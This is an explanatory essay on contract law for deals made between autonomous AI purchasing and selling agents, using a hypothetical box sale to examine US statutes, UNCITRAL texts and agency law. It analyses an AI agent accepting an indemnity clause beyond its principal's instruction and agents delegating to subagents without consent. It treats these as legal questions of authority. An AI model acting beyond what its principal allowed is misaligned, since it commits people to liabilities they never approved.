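# Contract Formation When Both Buyer and Seller Are Autonomous AI Agents

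## How two AI agents make a deal, and the contract law it meets

Contract formation is the part of contract law that determines whether two parties have made a binding agreement, and on what terms. Its rules developed around people who talk, write letters and sign papers. Companies and consumers now leave some of that work to AI agents. These are programs built on a language model that pursue a goal someone else has set, sending messages and making payments without approval at each step. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) treat them as market participants that search, negotiate and transact on behalf of people. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents are already negotiating supplier contracts while companies still work out how much authority to give them.

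When buyer and seller both use AI agents, a deal may close before any person has read its terms. Lawyers disagree about whether that makes a contract, whom it binds, and who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Some think existing law is enough, since statutes in the United States and a UN model law already provide for contracts that machines form. Others would apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for other people. Some doubt that two language models can agree to anything, and some want new rules.

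### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a mail-order company's purchasing manager tells an AI agent to buy 10,000 shipping boxes of a given size for no more than $0.50 each. The company is the agent's deployer, the person or firm that sets an agent to work on its own behalf. The software probably came from a provider, the company that makes or hosts the model.

The agent searches supplier sites and finds a packaging firm that sells through its own AI agent. The firm has given its agent a price file, which lists the box at $0.40, and some room to negotiate. The two agents then write to each other in ordinary sentences, without a script. The buyer's agent requests a quote for 10,000 boxes, the seller's agent names a price, and the buyer's agent may propose a lower one or raise another matter, such as delivery or returns. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let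 its employees' agents close real sales this way, with no preset protocol and no human sign-off.

Simulations of such bargaining usually add some structure. In *AgenticPay*, the test environment of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the buyer's agent starts with a product description, a private price limit and a list of negotiable terms. Each message must contain prose and one complete draft contract in a machine-readable format. A deal becomes final only when both agents have submitted compatible drafts, so an agent accepts by repeating the other side's contract exactly. Simulated agents usually reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), model agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement in 98.4% of cases when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did, after about three rounds on average.

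Outside the laboratory, acceptance can be much less tidy. It may be a message that reads "agreed", an automated click on a checkout page, or an order sent straight from one computer system to another. The buyer's agent then pays with credentials that its deployer has stored. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that Mastercard and Visa have both released platforms on which AI agents can pay on consumers' behalf. The packaging firm's warehouse then loads a truck, and the purchasing manager may not see the price until the invoice arrives.

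### Machines whose terms people fixed in advance

People have long made contracts through machines. Someone at the vending company sets the price of a chocolate bar, and the customer accepts it by inserting coins. In a web shop, the seller's staff write the product page and the conditions of sale, and the buyer can read them before clicking. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, points out that an ordinary online checkout combines every legally important step in one recognisable event. With an AI agent, the deployer may give a broad instruction weeks before the purchase, and the agent later picks the merchant and receives its terms only at the moment of buying. Humans still act, but a court would have to look for their acts in several places.

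Since the 1970s, firms that trade with each other regularly have gone further by linking their order systems, a practice known as electronic data interchange. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model principles for commercial contracts, gives the example of a car maker and a components supplier. Whenever the car maker's stock falls below a set level, the system generates and executes an order with no person involved. The orders bind both companies because both agreed beforehand to operate the system. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, observed that automated contracting was used mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for dealings under an agreed framework, such as the rules of an online platform. The mail-order company and the packaging firm have no such framework, and their agents have only just made contact.

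Some older systems make deals at prices that no person has seen. An airline's software sets fares by the hour, and trading algorithms buy and sell shares with each other at prices neither owner knows. Gilbert + Tobin argue that the owners still intend the price in a sense, because they programmed the rule that produces it. In *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, Holder and McDonald (2026) similarly distinguish electronic data interchange from AI agents. An order under electronic data interchange is predictable and traces back to specific human instructions, whereas an AI agent can negotiate new terms and reach results that its operator never programmed.

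### Why the instructions do not settle the output

A deterministic system is a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model normally works differently. It builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, with this formula:

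`probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / T)`

T is the temperature, a setting that the engineer chooses. The software then draws the next token at random, with these probabilities as weights.

Suppose the seller's agent has written "$0." and can continue only with "40", which has a score of 6, or "04", which has a score of 2. With these invented scores, the software writes "04" about once in 56 quotes at a temperature of 1, once in eight at a temperature of 2, and once in 3,000 at 0.5. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the message builds on any slip. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives this path-dependence as the reason a model can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions.

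Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, often fails to make the output repeat exactly, although in theory it should (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites this result along with Anthropic's warning to customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs. The programmer Willison (2025) summarises the lab's explanation. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which changes with the load, slightly changes the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them.

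Engineers can remove this variation too, but doing so slows the model. The lab's own method slowed it by 61.5%, while *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, a group that develops software for running models, reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The randomness is therefore an engineering and economic choice, and a deployer willing to accept a slower model could remove it.

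That would make the agent repeatable, so the same price file and the same messages would yield the same quote. But a buyer who worded its request a little differently would supply a new input, and nobody could work out the answer without running the model. If "04" happened to have the higher score, the agent would also repeat the error whenever it received the same input. With an ordinary program, one can read the rule and work out what it will do with a new input. UNCITRAL's guide to its model law treats "deterministic" and "rule-based" as near synonyms, but a language model can be deterministic without being rule-based. The guide's other description fits language models better. In that description, an AI system performs actions to achieve predefined objectives, while older systems simply perform predefined actions. "Buy 10,000 boxes for at most $0.50 each" is an objective that leaves open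 the supplier, the price below the ceiling and every other term.

### The box sale goes wrong

Suppose the seller's agent misreads the price file and offers the boxes at $0.04 instead of $0.40, and the buyer's agent accepts within seconds. The mail-order company now owes $400 for goods that should have cost $4,000. Nothing looks wrong on the buying side, because the price is well under the ceiling and the quantity is right. The packaging firm discovers the error when somebody reconciles the day's sales, perhaps after the boxes have shipped.

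In variant (b), the price is correct, but the seller's standard terms include an indemnity, a clause that makes the buyer cover the seller's legal losses if a third party sues over the goods. The purchasing manager's instruction covered price and quantity but not legal risk, yet the buyer's agent accepts the clause along with everything else. FBT Gibbons expects the hard cases to be ordinary ones like this, and gives a close parallel in which a procurement agent places a routine order after the supplier has changed its limitation-of-liability terms, and no human reviews the new wording.

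In variant (c), the agents agree on a Thursday to "delivery within five days", but neither raises whether that means calendar or business days. If it means calendar days, the boxes are due on Tuesday. If it means business days, they are due the following Thursday, the day after the mail-order company runs out.

### What a court looks for

**Offer.** An offer is a proposal that is definite enough to act on and shows that the person making it intends to be bound if the other side accepts. According to CISG-online's *Art. 14 CISG*, a proposal is definite enough under the UN convention on international sales if it indicates the goods and fixes the quantity and price, or provides a way to determine them. "10,000 boxes at $0.04" meets this test even if the figures are wrong.

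**Acceptance.** Under the same convention, any statement or conduct that indicates assent counts as acceptance, but silence alone does not, according to UNCITRAL's digest of cases on it. In a long exchange of messages, it can be hard to tell exactly when one side accepted. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, allows for mutual assent even when nobody can identify the offer, the acceptance or the moment of formation. The University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law* reproduces the passage. English and American courts also require consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange, and a sale of boxes for money meets that test.

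**Assent and the objective theory.** Assent is agreement to a deal as the law recognises it, and courts judge it from the outside. The classic American case is the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Zehmer had signed over a farm of some 471 acres for $50,000. The document was written on the back of a restaurant check, as Cooley Law School recounts, and Zehmer later said he had been joking, to make Lucy admit to not having the money. The court held Zehmer to the sale. If words and conduct, judged by a reasonable standard, show an intention to agree, the "real but unexpressed state" of a person's mind does not matter. English courts have taken an objective approach since *Smith v Hughes* in 1871. This rule, the objective theory, seems to suit AI agents because a court need not ask what goes on inside them. But no person wrote the words in the box sale, as Zehmer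 did in his, so a court must first decide whose outward expression they are.

**Attribution and authority.** The AI agents cannot be parties to the contract because English law lets only persons make contracts, and, as Holder and McDonald note, that includes companies but not software. Any contract is therefore between the mail-order company and the packaging firm, and a court connects them to it by attribution, which means treating what the program did as the act of a particular person. For human agents, attribution depends on authority, the power that a person (the principal) gives someone else to bind them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably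 believes that the agent may act and, as the open casebook publisher H2O explains, that belief is traceable to something the principal did.

Variant (b) shows why the source of the belief matters. If the buyer's agent writes that it has full power to accept the indemnity, that statement is not enough, because the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in American federal courts, provides that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's own acts. The packaging firm would have to point to the mail-order company's conduct, such as giving the agent a company account and a means of payment. A principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and then keeps its benefits may also become bound, through ratification. All of these definitions assume that the agent is a person who can hold a reasonable belief.

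**Mistake.** A party who is wrong about a deal is ordinarily still bound by it. LibreTexts' *Mistake* gives the example of a truck that turns out to be too weak for the trailer. The main exception for unilateral mistake, an error by one party only, applies when the other party knew or should have known of the error. Diana Stern, a lawyer, and Dazza Greenwood, who heads a Stanford research project on AI transaction systems, set out the American test in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. The error must concern a basic assumption of the contract and materially hurt the party who made it, and that party must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the error, or enforcement must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. According to Holder and McDonald, English law is stricter and typically requires that the other party actually knew.

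A human buyer who saw boxes at a tenth of the usual price would probably suspect an error, and a court could infer that suspicion from the price alone. But the mail-order company's manager did not see the price until the invoice came. The packaging firm has a related problem, because the *Restatement* defines a mistake as a belief that does not accord with the facts, and nobody at the firm ever believed that the boxes cost $0.04.

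## The view that existing electronic-contract law is enough

Instead of arguing mistake, the packaging firm could make the simpler argument that no contract exists because nobody at either company agreed to a price of $0.04. Those who think existing law is enough reply that American legislatures began passing laws in 1999 that rule out this argument. The drafters had online shops and automatic reordering in mind, but their wording is broad enough to cover AI agents.

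### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for each state to enact if it chooses. Every state except New York has enacted it, and it covers ordinary sales of goods. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or another electronic or automated means, used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Both agents in the box sale fit this definition. Even if a language model is not a "program" because it consists mostly of learned numbers, it falls under "other automated means".

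The drafters' official comments, which guide courts but do not bind them, use the simpler examples of an online bookshop and a car maker whose computer orders parts within pre-programmed limits. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could perform only within its preset programming. But they thought it conceivable that programs would come to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" within the Act's useful life. Borrowing from a 1996 article by the legal scholars Allen and Widdison, they described a computer that learns from experience and devises new instructions for itself. If that happened, courts could "construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

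A court could read "accordingly" to mean that an autonomous program is still an electronic agent, or that it falls outside the category, since the same comment describes an electronic agent as a mere tool. The first reading fits the rest of the Act better. Section 6 requires courts to interpret the Act to facilitate electronic transactions, and the drafters expected courts to apply it to unforeseen technologies.

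The Act applies only if each party has agreed to deal electronically. Under Section 5, a court may infer that agreement from the circumstances and the parties' conduct. In one of the drafters' examples, a man who hands out a business card with his e-mail address may have agreed to receive business messages there. In another, a buyer who has never dealt with the seller electronically signs a paper form that allows electronic notices in the fine print on its third page. That clause is probably not enough to show agreement. The box sale clearly meets the condition, because the packaging firm sells through an AI agent and the mail-order company sent its own agent to buy, with the means to pay.

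Section 5, however, concerns only whether the parties agreed to deal electronically. A company that agrees to trade by e-mail has not obviously agreed to let software choose its suppliers and accept their terms, yet the Act requires no separate consent to that. A company that dislikes the result can refuse to deal electronically next time, and it cannot waive that right by contract.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which one can prove in any manner, for instance by showing that a security procedure worked. This test looks circular for a program's message, since the dispute is about whose act the message was. The drafters' comment explains that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. It adds that the section ensures that records are attributed to the person "operating or programing" a machine rather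 than to the machine. In the comment's example, a computer orders goods when its inventory data reach set values and puts its owner's name on the order, and both the order and the signature are the owner's.

American sales law generally requires a signed writing when the price of goods is $500 or more. The box sale therefore needs one at the correct price of $4,000 but not at the mistaken price of $400. If one is needed, the company's name on its agent's order could serve as the signature.

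The words "operating or programing" can describe more than one company, which was less common in 1999. The packaging firm operates its agent, but a provider trained the model, and a third company may have written the software around it. The drafters' prefatory note points to the user, since it describes the Act as binding "the user of the machine", but the Act has no test for deciding who that is.

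Under Section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract between them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. Massachusetts enacted this rule word for word, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* shows. According to the comment to Section 14, a lack of human intent at the moment of formation does not prevent a contract, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under Section 15, a record counts as received once it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no person knows it is there. In variant (b), the mail-order company therefore cannot argue that it never received the indemnity merely because nobody opened the file.

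There are good reasons to treat the box sale like older automated deals. The car maker's system also places orders that no person reviews, and businesses have relied on such orders for decades. A rule that undid the box sale because no human was present would undo those orders too, unless courts could separate programs that follow rules from programs that pursue objectives. The other side often cannot tell which kind of program it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with a program at all. UNCITRAL gives a related reason for its own approach, which is to avoid having two regimes of contract law with different requirements depending on whether a human took part.

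### The federal statute, and New York

In 2000, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. It defines an electronic agent almost as the Uniform Act does, but specifies that the agent acts without human review "at the time of the action or response". The purchasing manager's earlier instruction, and any weeks spent testing the agent, therefore don't take an AI agent outside the definition.

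E-SIGN's operative rule, also in the U.S. Code, prohibits denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, so long as each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Much depends on this condition, but E-SIGN has no test for when an act is attributable, so a court has to find one in other law, usually state law. In most of the country, it can use section 9 of the Uniform Act, which in turn relies on existing rules for deciding whose act something was.

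New York did not adopt the Uniform Act. Its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives electronic signatures and records the same force as paper ones but has no counterpart to section 14, so the federal rule applies. A New York seller cannot escape a sale merely because two programs made it, but the buyer still has to show, under New York's ordinary law of contract and agency, that the seller's program acted for the seller. Many commercial contracts choose New York law, so companies elsewhere that use AI agents may also have to do without the Uniform Act's comment on where intention comes from.

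### The United Nations texts

Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts is the cross-border counterpart of section 14. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract that an automated system formed with a person or another system solely because no human reviewed or intervened in what the systems did. According to UNCITRAL, the convention was in force in 18 states in 2024, and more than 30 had put its substantive rules into their own law. UNCITRAL's status table for September 2026 lists Singapore, Russia and the Philippines among the parties (UNCITRAL, 2026). China and South Korea have signed but not ratified the convention, while Germany, France and Japan have neither signed nor ratified it. The convention applies only where the parties have their places of business in different states.

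Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier instruments do not adequately address AI's autonomy, and that differing national solutions hinder trade. In the guide to its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL assumes that existing contract law can apply to AI systems. But it also warns that treating AI contracting as electronic contracting with fewer humans may overlook obstacles, particularly the difficulty of tracing an output to the will of a particular party.

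The Model Law is a template for legislatures. It covers any automated system, and article 1 includes those that operate in a non-deterministic way, so their coverage does not depend on the drafters' commentary. Article 5 repeats the rule of the 2005 convention and extends it from whole contracts to individual actions, such as an offer or acceptance. Article 6 protects contracts written in computer code and contracts whose terms draw on changing data, so if the two agents had tied the price of the boxes to a daily cardboard index, that would not by itself invalidate the sale.

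Article 7 contains the rule that the American statutes lack. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Otherwise the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. A court may consider:

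- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

The person need not have known about each step the system took, and a court does not have to find out what the person was thinking.

The packaging firm is clearly the seller, because it set up the agent, supplied the price file and would have received the money. The provider built the model but had no stake in selling boxes. Article 7 leaves the firm free to sue the provider, but the firm cannot make the provider the seller in its place.

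Suppose instead that the firm sells on a marketplace whose own AI agent quotes prices for every merchant. The marketplace tunes the agent and sets its limits, while the firm owns the boxes and collects the price. The marketplace now has control and the firm gets the benefit, and the guide does not rank the factors. The marketplace's rules would probably determine who the seller is, because an agreed procedure takes priority. If the rules don't address the question, the seller's identity is open to argument.

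In variant (b), the mail-order company might deny having used the system "for that purpose", because it used its agent to buy boxes and never thought about indemnities. But Article 7 does not let a party deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, and the guide does not require the user to be aware of each operation. A court would probably attribute the acceptance to the company, and would then have to decide separately what follows from it. The guide treats attribution as finding the person behind an output and leaves the consequences to other law.

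Article 10 stops a party from using the machine as an excuse. If the packaging firm's agent promises delivery within five days and its dispatch software then loses the order, the firm is in breach, just as it would be if a clerk had lost it. UNCITRAL considered a broader duty on operators to ensure that their systems comply with the law, but settled on this narrower rule because the operator may be a third party.

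The Model Law has force only where a legislature adopts it, so a company must check the law of each country where it trades. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. In May 2026 UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) outlined a single text that would merge it with five older ones on electronic commerce, and observed that states' uptake of these texts remained uneven. Two regular trading partners can copy article 7 into their own framework agreement without waiting for a legislature.

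### Whether intention needs a mind

The 1999 drafters stated, without arguing for it, that intention comes from programming and using the machine. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay defend this view in *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026). They argue that legal intent has always been a device that legal institutions use to decide when conduct should have consequences, rather than a report on what went on in a mind.

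In contract law, they argue, intent separates enforceable commitments from social exchanges. Courts find intent when outward conduct leads others to rely reasonably on a commitment, which is why Zehmer lost his farm regardless of what he privately meant. Courts also find intent where there is no single mind to examine, as when they convict a corporation of a crime by attributing an employee's state of mind to it or by combining what several employees knew.

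Gervais and Nay then separate two questions that people often confuse. They think an AI system should not have legal status, with rights and standing of its own, but that this does not settle whether the law may attribute the system's conduct to someone as intentional. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher John Searle's claim that whatever meaning a computer's states have is borrowed from its designers. Even if Searle is right, they reply, the law has never required intent to be original, and a company's intent is borrowed too.

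On this view, the human decision to deploy the agents supplies the intent to be bound by the box sale, even though no person knew of that sale. Gervais and Nay add that an agent's freedom strengthens the case for binding its deployer, because someone who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how it will be used. In their experiment, AI agents negotiating a software licence arrived at terms that appeared in neither side's instructions.

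This convincingly answers the packaging firm's first argument. If contracts required a mind at the moment of agreement, courts would have to reconsider much of the settled law on companies and machines. However, two of the points supporting this answer are weaker than they look.

The comparison with corporations works because usually someone inside the company knew or wanted something, and the court attributes that state of mind to the company. In the box sale, there is no such specific state of mind to attribute. The firm's managers wanted to sell boxes at the prices in their file, and no employee or combination of employees wanted to sell at $0.04. The decision to deploy the agent shows that the firm wanted to make sales, which is enough to meet the threshold requirement, but it is much weaker evidence about the terms.

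The appeal to reliance has a similar gap. Lucy read Zehmer's signed paper and believed it, but nobody at the mail-order company believed anything about this sale until the invoice arrived. The company may rely on the price later, such as by selling its old stock cheaply or turning down another supplier, and the law might well protect that. It is harder to explain why the law should protect expectations about this deal that the company did not yet have when the two programs finished. Toomey, who denies that two models can assent, would reject the whole step.

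Gervais and Nay also hold that such a deal is valid only if the deployer authorized the system and the system stayed within that authority. The electronic-contract provisions do not contain that test. E-SIGN requires that an act be legally attributable, and the test under section 9 is whether it was the person's act. Gervais and Nay openly take the scope-of-authority requirement from agency law. They are therefore defending electronic-contract law and agency law together, and they leave to agency law the most important question in variant (b), which is whether an instruction about price and quantity also covers an indemnity.

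### What the rules leave open in the box sale

All these provisions remove an objection. A contract "may be formed" by electronic agents, and courts may not refuse to enforce it "solely" because agents formed it. The provisions protect otherwise valid contracts, but they do not establish that a particular exchange between agents is a contract, just as a statute forbidding courts to reject contracts for being written in pencil would not establish that a particular pencilled note was one.

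The Uniform Act's drafters wrote that it is "NOT a general contracting statute". In one of their illustrations, A e-mails an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday, and B e-mails an acceptance. The messages can't be challenged for being electronic, and they count as writings. But the agreement is unenforceable under ordinary sales law because neither message states a quantity. The result would be the same if two AI agents had written the messages.

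**Whether there was an offer.** The seller's agent quoted $0.04 for 10,000 boxes in reply to one buyer's request, which looks like an offer. The firm might answer that its agent gives quotes to anyone who asks, so its messages are closer to a web shop's price list. Under the 2005 convention, a proposal that is generally accessible and addressed to no one in particular is only an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound. This rule, which UNCITRAL would keep in its merged text, covers proposals made through interactive ordering applications but probably not a quote written for one named buyer.

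Whether the quote was an offer or an invitation can decide who loses money. If it was an offer, the buyer's agent formed the contract by accepting it. If it was an invitation, the buyer's order was the offer, and the packaging firm could still refuse it. If the firm's agent confirmed the order automatically, the firm is bound just as if the quote had been an offer. But if a member of staff had to release each order, that person could have spotted the price and declined, without the firm having to rely on the law of mistake. The electronic-contract statutes treat both automatic confirmation and release by staff as valid ways of trading, and they do not classify the quote.

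Section 14 protects a contract even if nobody reviewed the "resulting terms", so the mail-order company cannot avoid the indemnity simply because no person read it. Under the section's third paragraph, the substantive law determines whether the indemnity is part of the contract. In American sales law, the answer may depend on the order of the messages. If the seller's quote included its standard terms and the buyer's agent accepted them, the indemnity is presumably part of the contract. If the buyer's agent sent an order and the seller's agent confirmed it with the indemnity added, the Uniform Commercial Code treats the clause as a proposed addition. Between merchants, such an addition does not become part of the contract if it materially alters the deal, and courts have often treated indemnities as material.

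The old rules for conflicting paper forms support this view, because they give a usable answer to a dispute between two language models without requiring a court to understand either model. But applying them requires identifying the offer and the reply, which may be difficult in a long exchange where both agents keep proposing changes.

The Uniform Act has one rule of its own that could help the buyer. Under section 8, a record is unenforceable against a recipient if the sender prevented the recipient from storing or printing it. A seller whose terms appear only in a chat window that blocks saving might be unable to enforce them.

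In variant (c), the statutes don't settle whether "within five days" means calendar or business days. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws defined agreement as the parties' bargain in fact, which a court finds in their language and the circumstances, including trade usage where the governing law allows it. The two firms have never dealt with each other, so they have no past practice to consult. If the packaging trade has a usual meaning for the phrase, that meaning will probably prevail. Otherwise, the court has to interpret a phrase that no person chose.

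Attribution rules treat the mistaken price as the packaging firm's, and the law of mistake then decides whether the firm can get out of the contract. Section 10 of the Uniform Act and the optional article 8 of the Model Law have special rules for errors, but these are better treated with the question of whose knowledge counts. UNCITRAL also considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind when a machine has acted. One suggestion was to look at how the party designed the system and the circumstances in which it put the system into operation. The commission left the rule out and trusted judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

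The comment to section 14 similarly derives intention from the programming and use of the machine. By that test, the packaging firm intended to sell at $0.40, the figure in the file it gave the agent. Under a test based on what the words conveyed to a reasonable buyer, the firm offered the boxes at $0.04, unless a reasonable buyer would have seen that the figure was wrong. The two tests rarely give different results for a vending machine, which shows the price somebody entered, but a language model can write a different price. The Uniform Act leaves the choice between the tests to ordinary contract law.

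## The view that the law of agency should govern, and the reply that software is only a tool

The electronic-contract rules bind the mail-order company to whatever its agent accepted, but they leave open whether the company ever allowed its agent to accept an indemnity. Agency law starts with that question, so some scholars would treat an AI agent much as the law treats an employee who buys for a firm. The deployer would answer only for what the agent did within its actual or apparent authority. Others reply that a program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, however it behaves.

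### What authority adds to attribution

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White made the older case for agency law in a 2009 article and a 2011 book. They argued that an agent's authority includes the discretion to make decisions the principal would not have made, and that programs that conclude contracts for companies have this discretion and so function like legal agents. Seng and Tan (2021), two legal scholars who oppose the idea, quote this central step in the Singapore working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. Chopra and White did not think their view required giving programs rights or property. They argued that a program could have authority to bind its operator without being a legal person, just as the common law lets a child make a contract that binds a parent even where the child could not make the same contract for itself.

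Chopra and White also thought agency law would allocate losses better. If the purchasing manager typed 100,000 boxes instead of 10,000, the principal would have given the agent a wrong rule. They would call this a specification error, and the mail-order company should pay for it. The misread price file would be a malfunction error. The indemnity would be an induction error, because the agent entered a contract its principal would have refused. Where a separate company operates the agent, as eBay does with automatic bidding, they would let whoever suffers a malfunction or induction error recover from the operator, because the operator has the most control. They objected that treating software as only a tool would make the user bear all of these losses.

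Seng and Tan answer that the bidder, the seller and eBay each have a program on such a platform. As the developer and operator of all three, eBay would be responsible for malfunctions anyway. That works for an auction site, but the box sale has no platform in the middle, and the packaging firm operates an agent that runs on someone else's model. Under their approach, the firm bears the loss unless it can recover it from its provider.

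More importantly, agency law would limit what binds the deployer. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes an act to the person who uses the system, even if that person never wanted the outcome. Suppose the mail-order company's supplier page states that its purchasing agent may settle price, quantity and delivery, and that the legal department must approve everything else. The packaging firm's agent sends the indemnity anyway, and the purchasing agent accepts it. Under agency law, the purchasing agent lacks actual authority because the company withheld it. It also lacks apparent authority, because nobody who had read the page could reasonably think the agent could accept the clause without approval. The packaging firm could have seen the limit, so it cannot enforce the clause. Had the company not disclosed the limit, a seller who reasonably believed the agent had ordinary purchasing powers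 could have enforced its terms against the company.

### How much room an instruction leaves

The purchasing manager's instruction covered only price and quantity. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) considers a vaguer one, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user does not specify the platform, the kind of transaction or the marketing method, so the agent has to fill the gaps. The *Restatement* has rules for human agents with the same problem. An agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants done, and must sometimes go back and ask. Authority also extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

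Variant (b) depends largely on whether accepting an indemnity is incidental to buying boxes. Nobody can buy from a firm with standard terms without accepting some of them, so authority to buy must cover terms like a payment date and a returns period. It is less clear that this authority covers an indemnity. A court would probably consider how common such clauses are in the packaging trade and how large the liability could be compared with a $4,000 order. If an experienced buyer would have called the manager first, the agent should have checked with the manager too. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, since such agents are more likely to ask. But questions take up the principal's time, and having to answer many of them could remove the benefit of delegating the order.

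The *Restatement* also restricts delegation. An agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The buyer's agent might pass the seller's terms to a second program that specialises in reviewing contracts, and that program might approve the indemnity. A court applying agency law would then have to decide whether the purchasing manager had agreed to the use of the second program. Kolt thinks courts could perhaps adapt the rule to AI agents, but doubts that conventional agency law can deal fully with agents that delegate on a large scale.

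### The reply that a program cannot be an agent

In 2006 the *Restatement* rejected the idea that software can be a legal agent. It defines principals and agents as persons, who can hold rights and owe duties. Its comments describe computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a line that Harvard's JOLT Digest quotes in an article on AI agents' access to websites. Seng and Tan cite another comment that bears on Chopra and White's example of the child. Under that comment, a child who shops online with a parent's permission can bind the parent, but the computer is not the parent's agent "because it is not a person". Even a child must understand enough to consent to the role of agent and carry it out.

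A tool can still bind the person who uses it. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the neighbourhood store and pays the store afterwards. The owner owes for the beer even if the dog goes without being told, because the owner is buying through the dog. Seng and Tan treat AI agents the same way, citing a 1933 American case in which the court found a contract of sale when a coin-operated device dispensed gas with no employee involved.

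Chopra and White had objected that this approach led American courts to inconsistent results, because some judges reasoned that objects cannot consent, so a coin-operated locker could not agree to look after a parcel and a bank's night depository could not accept a deposit. Seng and Tan read the cases differently. The locker company avoided liability because it did not have exclusive control over the contents. In the bank case, the court treated the deposit as an offer that the bank still had to accept, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later held that a night deposit could make the bank the customer's debtor. On this reading, the results depended on the type of transaction and would have been the same without a machine.

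Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement* as its sole Reporter, defended its position in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. She regards agentic AI as an instrumentality that a developer creates and a user deploys, "not the common law agent of either". A legal agent has agreed to act for someone else, owes that person loyalty and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. A program, however complex, meets none of these conditions. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews DeMott's article and largely agrees with it.

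An AI agent's lack of assets matters when it exceeds its authority. A human agent who accepts a term without authority breaks an implied promise of having it, and the other side can sue the agent. But if the mail-order company escapes the indemnity because its AI agent exceeded its authority, the packaging firm has no agent to sue. Seng and Tan point out that it is hard to see how a program could make that promise or how anyone could enforce it.

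Seng and Tan also relied on the claim that such systems have no true autonomy and act only within parameters that people set. Kolt thinks it is out of date to describe AI agents as machines that simply respond to their programming. The box sale supports him, since its agents choose their counterparties and negotiate their own terms. DeMott's argument does not depend on the claim that these systems lack autonomy, because legal personhood comes from a legislature's decision, which no amount of autonomy can replace.

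DeMott would still let courts borrow from agency law in one case, when a company presents a program to the public as able to deal for it. Apparent authority could then give judges what DeMott calls "anchor points for liability". Mik doubts that this is necessary, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. Apparent authority also requires a third party who perceives both a principal and an agent, and a customer using an Amazon shopping bot may think of it simply as Amazon. Mik expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply between two AI agents.

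Mik is right that the deployer can be liable without apparent authority. But apparent authority also limits the deployer's liability, and the tool theory has no such limit of its own. The JOLT Digest article shows how the two approaches might be combined. It accepts that programs are instrumentalities, yet it limits an AI agent's access rights to the task the user delegated and whatever is incidental to it.

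### An airline and its chatbot

As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a briefing by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Writers on both sides instead discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

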